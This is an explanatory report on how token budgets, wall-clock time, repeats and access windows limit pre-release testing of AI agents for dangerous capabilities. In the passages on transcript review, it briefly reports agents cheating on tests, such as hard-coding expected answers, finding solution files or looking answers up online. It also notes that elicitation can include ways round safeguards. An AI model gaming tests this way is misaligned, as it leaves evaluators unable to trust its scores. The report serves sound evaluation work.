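# Compute cost and wall-clock time as limits on testing AI agents before release

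## What testing an AI agent before release involves

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Outside organisations sometimes run their own tests. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to add first. If a model turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology, its developer might make it decline certain requests from the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

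Many of these tests are agentic evaluations, which test a model as an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Agentic evaluations are slow and expensive, and a tester may run out of money, staff, time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) before finishing one. An unfinished evaluation usually still produces a score, but it can be unclear what that score means.

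Question-and-answer tests, an older kind of test, rarely raise this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes some items of this sort, one of which asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The model gives one short reply, and a program compares it with the answer key. Another task in the study is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes a human expert about eight hours. An agent has to read the existing code, write new code, run it, look at the errors and try again, and each step takes at least one reply.

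### From task to report

Testers first choose tasks. In one mid-length task used by Kwa and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the agent must write a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from sample files. A skilled person needs 56 minutes. Like the other longer tasks in the study, it consists of written instructions, some starter files and a scoring program that marks the result between 0 and 1. To test hacking skill, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, which its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described in 2024. The agent has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system, so scorers only need to check whether it found the flag.

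Testers also need somewhere to run the agent, normally a sandbox, an isolated environment that AISI says limits the model's access to outside systems and data. Setting this up takes a good deal of engineering. AISI published its testing toolkit, Inspect, in 2024, and METR has built its platform on it. But AISI noted in June 2026 that most teams build from scratch the systems they need to run untrusted code, manage calls to model providers, and host models.

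A language model on its own only produces text. The tester turns it into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On the data-conversion task, the model might write a command that lists the sample files. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, and the whole attempt is called a run.

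An agent's performance depends on how well its prompts, scaffold and settings suit the model. Evaluators call improving these elicitation. They can reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or find a better way to condense the record of earlier steps to fit the amount of text the model can take in at once. AISI's methods also include extra training on similar tasks and ways round the model's safeguards. Evaluators do this work on practice tasks and keep the final test tasks separate, so that they don't tune the agent to the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the items for the final test. The guide covers automated tests in general, but the network considers that much of its advice applies to agents too.

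The tester then limits the tokens and time that each run may use. The token budget is the most tokens a run may use before the tester's software stops it. The time limit caps wall-clock time, the real time that passes, including any wait for a busy model to respond. In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) advised a token budget worth at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the number of tokens needed at thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for work that takes weeks. A tester who sets the same budget for every task will therefore cut off the longest tasks first.

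Then the tester runs each task several times, because the same agent with the same instructions can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR found this variation large even with the randomness in the model's word choice set to zero. NAAIMES recommends starting with a small batch of runs to find faults before paying for the full set.

The scoring program marks each run, but someone has to read the transcript to learn why a run failed. The transcript records what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs in which agents based on nine models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two agents used a tool in fewer than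 half of their turns, although their instructions called for one in every turn. Failures of this kind are weak evidence of whether the model had the skill to find the flag.

METR calls a failed run a spurious failure if its cause is fixable and doesn't indicate a lack of capability. The elicitation guidelines published with its protocol (METR, 2024) give many examples. A bug in the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Slow servers can also cause a spurious failure if a connection the agent is using interactively expires while it waits for the model. The tester can fix the fault and run the task again, patch over it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical idea, still counts as a failure. METR also described an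 intermediate category, tradeoffs, in which a fix might harm performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it uses up its budget.

This sorting takes judgement and a lot of staff time. METR warned that a tester who wrongly treats failures as spurious will overestimate the model, while one who misses fixable failures will underestimate it. It also described its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. Transcripts of successes matter too. NAAIMES lists cases in which a model scored well without solving the problem, by looking up the answers online or by finding solution files left in the test environment.

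After the reruns, the tester combines the results and writes the report. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to explain why each imperfect run fell short and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Many reports also give a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. If a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take an hour, and almost none that take a day, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model succeeds that often only on shorter tasks. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The hour is human working time, and the agent may take much more or much less.

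### Who tests, and when

Developers do much of this testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, while outside assessors may confirm the findings or add expertise. Some outside assessors are government institutes, such as AISI. The network behind the NAAIMES guide links bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Other assessors are nonprofits, such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, or commercial firms, such as Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

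An outside tester can begin only when the developer provides the model, and the period in which the tester can use it before release is called the access window. METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team with a few million dollars could complete it in around a month. However, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The developer may also supply a checkpoint, a version saved at some point in training, instead of the finished model, and continue to adjust the model during testing. Results for the checkpoint then apply to the released version only to the extent that the two are alike.

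The launch date works as a deadline for testing because the developer sets it and the tester has little power to move it. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluations, and the British regime was still voluntary in August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that called for a framework for government access up to thirty days before release. Testing can continue after launch, and AISI does some of its work then, but by that time the public has the model and a bad result can no longer inform the decision to release it. A bad result on the last day before launch is little more useful, because the developer has no time to fix the problem and have the model tested again.

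In 2024 AISI described one way to work under such deadlines, starting with automated tests that take a few days and bringing in human experts for one or more further weeks only if the results are surprising or worrying. AISI did not say how often the quick tests would miss something that slower ones would find.

More recently, some developers have let outside testers work inside the company for extended periods, with access to internal systems. These testers are called embedded evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

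### Lower and upper bounds on capability

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a certain kind of network without help. The tester makes ten runs and one succeeds. If the transcript shows that the agent really did the work, the answer is yes. The nine failures help to estimate how often an attacker could expect to succeed, but the one genuine success is enough to set a lower bound on the model's capability. A common measure, pass@k, follows the same logic. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines it as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

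If all ten runs fail, the tester has learned much less. Saying that the model cannot do the task is a claim about the best performance anyone could get from it. After release, many thousands of people may try prompts and scaffolds that the tester never thought of, with no deadline. METR makes the same point about widely used models in its guidelines, and concludes that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

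Evaluators cannot try every scaffold, so they cannot prove that a result is the best a model can achieve. The basic check in METR's protocol is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve on the result. The evaluator then adjusts the score for gains that later work on the model might bring and compares it with a danger threshold fixed in advance. If the margin of error still includes the threshold, METR advises rerunning all the tasks as often as necessary or treating the model as above the threshold.

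Stopping a test early leaves the lower bound on what an agent can do intact, because the successes so far still count, but it weakens the case for an upper bound. That case depends on patient elicitation, reruns after spurious failures and long attempts at the hardest tasks, and a hurried tester is likely to skip some of these. A small token budget has a similar effect within a single run, so AISI recommends measuring success at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. A rate that has levelled off is better evidence that the model is near its limit, at least with that scaffold. METR's fallback of treating an unresolved case as dangerous protects the public from a dangerous model being declared safe. However, a developer may then have to hold back or restrict a harmless model because the testers ran out of time, and a company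 with a launch date has a reason to resist that.

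## The arithmetic of tasks, repeats and run length

A tester can estimate the cost of an agentic evaluation before starting it. The number of runs is the number of tasks, times the repeats of each task, times the number of configurations. A configuration is one combination of model version, scaffold, settings and token budget. Multiplying the number of runs by the average cost of a run gives the computing bill, and grading and staff time come on top:

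total cost = (tasks × repeats × configurations × average cost per run) + grading + staff time

In mid-2025 METR tested six models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families on 131 tasks in software engineering and AI research. It ran each model eight times on each task, for 1,048 runs per model and 6,288 in all. METR capped the two DeepSeek-R1 models at 8 million tokens per run and the other four models at 2 million, so the full set of runs could use at most about 8.4 billion tokens for each R1 model and 2.1 billion for each of the others.

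METR used one scaffold, with slight changes for each model, and one token budget per model. A team testing just one model with three scaffolds, each at two token budgets, would have six configurations and would again need 6,288 runs.

### What a single run costs

The cost of a run usually grows faster than the number of steps. At each step the scaffold sends the model the record of everything that has happened so far, and the model reads it all again. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. After 200 steps it has read about 40 million. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists this growth and retries among the hidden costs of evaluating agents. A scaffold can slow the growth by condensing the record, at the risk of losing something the agent needs later.

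Providers often charge less for text that the model has read recently and that is still in their cache. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the Inspect toolkit, gives an example price list in which cached text costs a tenth or a twentieth of the normal input price. The discount lasts only until the cache expires, which happens after five minutes in an example in UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, another page of the manual. If too many runs share too few connections, each one waits so long between steps that its cached text expires and is charged at full price.

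Testers also have to decide which tokens a budget counts. By default, Inspect counts everything the model reads and writes, but testers can set it to count only what the model writes. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record each time, a budget of 2 million tokens read and written would stop the agent after about 45 steps, when the record was only 90,000 tokens long. Two evaluations that both report a "2-million-token budget" may therefore have allowed their agents very different numbers of steps.

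### Why testers repeat each task

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing software, and made ten passes through it with each of twelve configurations (three models, two scaffolds and two settings for randomness). That took 60,000 runs and 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 tokens per run. Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

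In one pair of their runs, the same agent tried the same repair twice with the randomness in its word choice set to zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the wording differed slightly, which led to a different first command. One run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Runs can differ even with the randomness set to zero because the computation still has small rounding differences, which depend on factors such as which other requests the server is handling.

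If an agent succeeds at a single task with probability p and the tester makes n independent runs, the standard error of the measured success rate (roughly, how far it typically lands from the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 50% and eight runs, that is about 18 percentage points. In 29% of such batches, the agent would succeed two or fewer times, or six or more. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

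An average over many tasks is steadier, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of such an average into two parts:

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

In this formula, n is now the number of tasks and T the number of runs per task. The first part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks (σ_b²), and the second from differences between runs of the same task (σ_w²). Adding tasks shrinks both parts, while adding repeats shrinks only the second. A tester who is limited to 400 runs and wants a good estimate of the average should therefore use many tasks with few repeats. Assuming that σ_b² is five times σ_w², Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. In the least consistent case they measured,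 σ_b² was only about 0.4 times σ_w², and the same calculation still gives a reduction of 61%.

This advice has limits for safety testing. It works only if more tasks exist, and long, realistic tasks are slow to build. Once a tester has used every available task, only repeats can reduce the error further. A developer may also care much more about a few dangerous tasks than about the average. The average over METR's 131 tasks would not settle whether a model can break into one particular kind of network, and the 18 points apply again to that question.

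Testers need still more runs to compare agents, as when they check during elicitation whether a new prompt or scaffold has helped. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs required. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation in their data, one pass through the 500 tasks is enough to detect an improvement of ten points. An improvement of two points takes about nine passes with each agent, and one point takes 36, or 18,000 runs per agent. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the conventional 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost is a concern for groups with little computing power.

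### What a series of failures can rule out

Often the agent fails every time, and the tester then wants to know how high the true success rate could be. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence. That rate is 26% after ten failures and about 3% after 100. For large n, it is approximately 3/n.

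| Runs per task | Standard error if the true rate is 50% | Highest rate compatible with no successes | Runs needed for 131 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 points | 31% | 1,048 |
| 10 | 16 points | 26% | 1,310 |
| 30 | 9 points | 10% | 3,930 |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% | 13,100 |
| 300 | 3 points | 1% | 39,300 |

A small success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92% chance in 50. A tester who sees ten failures therefore hasn't ruled out an agent that would usually succeed for someone who made a few dozen tries. Even seeing 100 failures does not rule out a success rate so high that an attacker making 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.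 To rule out that risk, the tester needs many more runs than the attacker would make.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same. A broken tool violates the first assumption, since it can make all 100 runs fail for the same reason. The 3% bound then applies to the agent with the broken tool and is weak evidence about the model.

The repeated-tries formula also works only for one task at a time. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on its first try and 52.9% within five tries. If every task had given it the same 34.4% chance, five tries would have raised the figure to 88%. The gain was smaller because some tasks were nearly hopeless for the agent while others were easy. It was smaller still in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer. In five attempts at each of 50 tasks, OpenAI's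 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, so allowing five tries instead of one raised its score only from 87.2% to 88.0%. Extra tries are most informative on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, but a tester has to run some tries to find out which tasks those are.

### How long the runs take

Separate runs don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough computing capacity can start all 1,048 at once. Within a run, most steps have to wait for the one before, because an agent can't read a command's output before running the command or correct an error before seeing it. An evaluation therefore takes at least as long as its longest run, however many machines the tester has.

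Suppose an agent writes 2 million tokens in a run and the model produces 50 tokens a second. The run takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, not counting time spent on tools. At most 15 such runs fit one after another in a seven-day access window.

The speed is realistic for a large model. In *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 produced 52 tokens a second and GPT-5.6 Terra produced 104. At 104 tokens a second, the run would take a little over five hours, and 31 runs would fit into the week.

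Testing rarely ends with the first batch. A rerun after a spurious failure can't begin until someone has found and fixed the fault, so each round of fixes adds another 11 hours. Resuming from the point where the fault occurred saves some of that time, but only if the earlier steps are still sound. The limit of 15 rounds in the week assumes no pauses between rounds to read transcripts or make repairs. If staff do that work during the day and start the next runs in the evening, they get one round a day, or seven in the week.

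### Queues, errors and slow tools

A tester can rarely start every run at once. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the main constraint on parallel calls to a model is usually the provider's rate limit rather than the tester's own computers. Inspect allows up to 100 simultaneous connections per model by default and reduces the number when the provider starts rejecting requests. A tester can raise this maximum, but that doesn't change the provider's limit.

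Suppose 100 runs can proceed at a time and each takes 11 hours, as in the illustration. METR's 1,048 runs would then take eleven batches, or just over five days, leaving less than two days of a seven-day window for everything else. If all 1,048 could run at once, they would finish in 11 hours, and adding more capacity would not shorten that time.

Errors also add delays. When a provider refuses or drops a request, Inspect waits three seconds before retrying, then waits longer after each further failure. By the tenth attempt the wait is 25 minutes. If each wait is double the last, the ten waits total about 51 minutes, during which the agent does nothing.

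The type of time limit determines whether such delays count against the agent. Inspect can limit either clock time or working time. Working time excludes time spent waiting for a connection, retrying failed requests or waiting for a person to approve an action. If a run reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the agent has produced, which UK AISI notes is nearly always marked wrong. A busy server can therefore cause a capable agent to fail under a clock-time limit. A working-time limit avoids this, but the run may take far longer than the limit in clock time, so UK AISI advises setting a clock-time limit as well.

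METR expected that five of the six models it evaluated would not benefit much from more than their allotted tokens. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which METR had difficulty running with a larger token budget because the connection to the model was unreliable.

Tools take time too. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used existing logs to work out how two agent benchmarks divide their time between the model and its environment. The environment took about 34% of evaluation time on WebArena, where agents use simulated websites, and about 41% on TAU2-Bench, where a second language model plays a customer. On AIME, a set of mathematics problems that needs no tools, the model accounted for nearly all of the time.

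If the same shares applied to the illustrative run, its 11 hours of writing would become a total of 17 to 19 hours, and only eight or nine such runs would fit into a week one after another. Doubling the model's speed would cut the total time by only about a third on WebArena and 30% on TAU2-Bench, because the websites and the simulated customer would be as slow as before. The shares come from one set of logs for each benchmark, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of task. An agent that has to train a small model or scan a large network could spend much more of its time waiting.

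Faulty tools cause delays and also lower scores. Yang and colleagues made tool calls fail at random in their planning benchmark to imitate network problems. The agent's scores dropped noticeably when one call in ten failed, and dropped further when three in ten did. The drop was largest on the longer and harder tasks, which also take the longest to rerun.

### What money can buy

A larger budget pays for more parallel runs, up to the provider's rate limit. Testers can use these runs to do more repeats, get tighter bounds after a series of failures, and test several configurations at once. The steps within each run must still happen one after another, and an outside tester depends on the developer or provider for the model's speed.

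Human review is also hard to speed up with money. METR had another model score the transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating, and its staff read those that scored 8 or more. They found 38 attempts to cheat across the six models, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it would pass its tests. Without this screening, reading the transcripts of one model's 1,048 runs would take 175 hours, assuming ten minutes each, which is more than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Extra readers would shorten that, but they would have to know the tasks well enough to tell a broken tool from a model's lack of skill. Few people can do this, and a tester with two weeks' notice has little time to train more.

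Elicitation has the same difficulty. METR spent about one workday on each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, and acknowledged that the models might perform much better with other scaffolds. A bigger team can try different ideas at the same time, but it still has to wait for results when one improvement builds on the last.

Calculations like these show where a limit must bind for a given run length, but they can't show how often testers have reached it, because many runs are much shorter than 11 hours. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 90 seconds per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates, from simulated response times, that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of computer use. About 250 runs of that length would fit into a week in sequence. In an earlier test, METR gave DeepSeek-R1 16 hours for each AI research task (*DeepSeek-R1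 Evaluation Results*, 2025). A week would fit only ten attempts that each used the full 16 hours continuously.

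## Experiments that varied the token budget

A tester can use one set of long runs to compare an agent's scores on the same tasks at different token budgets. If the agent finds the flag after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a success at any budget above 12 million and as a failure at any budget below it. AISI calls a plot of the success rate against the budget a capability curve. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, but an agent that can see how many tokens it has left might submit earlier.

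### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment that varied the token budget. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, each ran a subset of their private hacking tasks with models released before November 2025 and others released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction, in which the scaffold condenses the record of earlier steps.

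Larger budgets had rarely changed results with earlier models, which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. In this experiment, success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These included some of the harder tasks, which matter most to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

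The samples were large enough to show that the budget matters but too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why the newer ones gained more.

### What a logarithmic relation implies

In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate the risk of a small budget, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.64 doublings, and 25 points divided by 4.64 is about 5.4 points per doubling:

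success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(budget / 2 million)

| Token budget per run | Success rate if the line holds |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0% |
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 250 million | 42.5% |
| 2.4 billion | 60% |

Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% would therefore take about 48 times as many tokens. A tester who allowed only 1 million tokens per run would see almost nothing but failures, however many times the agent tried. If a hundred such runs all failed, the tester could put the success rate at that budget below about 3%, but still wouldn't know how often the agent would succeed with more tokens.

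The line cannot continue forever, because success rates cannot exceed 100%, and AISI did not test budgets above 50 million tokens. The 60% figure illustrates how quickly costs would grow if the relation held and is not a forecast for any real model.

The mix of tasks may explain part of the logarithmic pattern. Suppose each task needs a minimum number of tokens, and these minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 million as between 10 and 20 million. Each doubling of the budget would then provide enough tokens for the same number of additional tasks. But if nearly all the tasks needed about 20 million tokens, success would jump at that budget and change little elsewhere. The slope measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the slope on another.

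### Tests outside hacking

The mid-2026 AISI post that introduced capability curves drew on a longer paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In it, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside hacking. Every model used the same simple scaffold with compaction and attempted every task ten times. In half of the runs, the scaffold told the agent whether its answer was right. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

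The researchers then compared their results with the budgets that other evaluators typically use. Where a benchmark's published limits varied, they used the highest. They converted limits given in turns or hours into approximate token counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest typical budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
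| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve tasks. AISI reports a much larger rise for the two software benchmarks, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Some evaluators already allow enough tokens to capture most of that rise. Testers who cap these tasks at 1 million tokens will miss much of it, but raising the cap on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million will add little.

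On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. The agents in this test had no tools for checking their medical answers. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the model that graded the answers may have hidden some gains.

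Some of the measured gain came from extra guesses. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and a larger budget left room for more answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not. An attacker can usually get this feedback by seeing whether an exploit has worked, but someone using a model to answer an open research question often cannot.

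Agents often started repeating answers before they used up their token budget. In runs without feedback, repetition ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used the whole budget. A larger budget alone would not have changed most of these runs. The agents repeated themselves even though the scaffold prompted them after each answer to refine it or try something quite different.

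### One long run or several short ones

A tester could save a lot of time by starting ten short runs at once instead of doing one long run, if the short runs were as informative. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run using the full token budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs solved 61% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, against 42% for the single run, and also did better on HealthBench.

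On the other three benchmarks, where agents work with tools over many steps, short runs were a much weaker substitute for a long one. Ten short runs outperformed a single run with the same total budget only when that budget reached roughly 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At lower totals, each short run ended before the agent had made enough progress. Splitting the budget also tended to help newer models less. With Claude Opus 4.6, ten short runs did worse than a single run on FrontierMath and TerminalBench even at the largest budget tested.

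*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that long runs lose this advantage at very large budgets. It measured the quality of solutions from four agent systems on the Elo scale used in chess, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, its best attempt will beat the other batch's best with those odds, so repeated attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. All four systems kept improving as their budgets grew, but by the largest budgets each was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. Beyond that point, separate attempts would add more than a longer run, provided that the tester could tell which attempt was best. They could also run at the same time.

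### Longer tasks take more tokens

The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that are easy to confuse. Extra tokens can make an agent more likely to succeed at a given task. Longer tasks also take more tokens because they involve more work, even for an agent that is certain to succeed.

AISI measured the second effect by finding the cheapest successful run for each of 289 tasks. Of these, 211 were METR software tasks and 78 were AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. The number of tokens followed a power law:

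tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens followed this pattern, which suggests that wasted effort is not the main cause. Results varied considerably around the trend, and AISI described the underlying work as forthcoming.

AISI's rough figures of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's work rise faster than they would under this formula. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take 40 times as many tokens as an hour. A billion tokens for the week would then mean 25 million for the hour, which is near or above the top of what most people would call "millions".

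The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, including any that need more tokens than the testers allowed. For solved tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run underestimates a suitable budget, because most attempts would probably fail if testers allowed only that many.

*The Last Ones* is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database, in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's tests, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, twelve times the fixed cap of 2.5 million that AISI had used for its shorter hacking tasks. Under that cap, even the models capable of completing the attack would have failed.

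This threshold comes from one task and the models available at the time, and a more efficient model might need fewer tokens. A flat curve on the same task can have more than one cause. McFadyen and colleagues analysed runs of up to 100 million tokens, in which performance levelled off for two of five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed a large share of the steps.

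*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style computer use, provides some weaker evidence of the same pattern outside software and hacking. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, and on none of those that take more than two hours. These averages show how many steps agents took, but not how many they would have needed to succeed.

### Time horizons at different budgets

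A budget that cuts off the longest tasks also lowers a model's measured time horizon. AISI recalculated 80% time horizons for its hacking tasks at several budgets, counting any success that needed more tokens than the budget allowed as a failure. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models as a group, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

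These changes are large, but if tokens were the only limit, the power law implies that twenty times as many tokens would allow tasks about 20 to 70 times as long. The horizon of the leading models grew only about sevenfold. A plausible reason is that on many longer tasks the agents also lacked skill or made mistakes they couldn't recover from. A bigger budget would close only part of the gap between such an agent and a skilled person.

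The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A developer who schedules evaluations based on the slower trend could leave too much time between them.

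The horizons at the larger budget are less certain. AISI says it kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. Its long-horizon estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. An estimate of 14 hours is near the limit of what such a set can measure, and a different result on one or two tasks could change it considerably.

### Runs of a billion tokens

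Some tests now allow far more than 50 million tokens. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. In the original study, most attempts could use up to 1 billion tokens and had no time limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, with one minor test failure. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

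Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days. An outside tester given the 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten described to NPR could not have finished it before the model's release, even with unlimited money. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt but stops each attempt after seven days, so some could run out of time before using all their tokens.

MirrorCode shows what agents can do with a very large budget, but it is weaker evidence of how much the budget contributed. AISI reports that one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, so the model and the number of tokens used changed together. The original programs are also open source, so models may have seen their code during training. However, Epoch AI found that models succeeded on some programs that passed its check for memorisation and failed on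 some that did not, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results. Even with these budgets, the best score in July 2026 was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### When a larger budget made little difference

METR originally capped its runs at 2 million tokens because its agents stopped improving well before that point. It later allowed more for some models, including 8 million for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 million for OpenAI's o3. A cap that is more than enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next, but raising it doesn't always help. In its March 2026 study, AISI acknowledged that METR's results suggested performance on some software tasks might not keep improving at high budgets.

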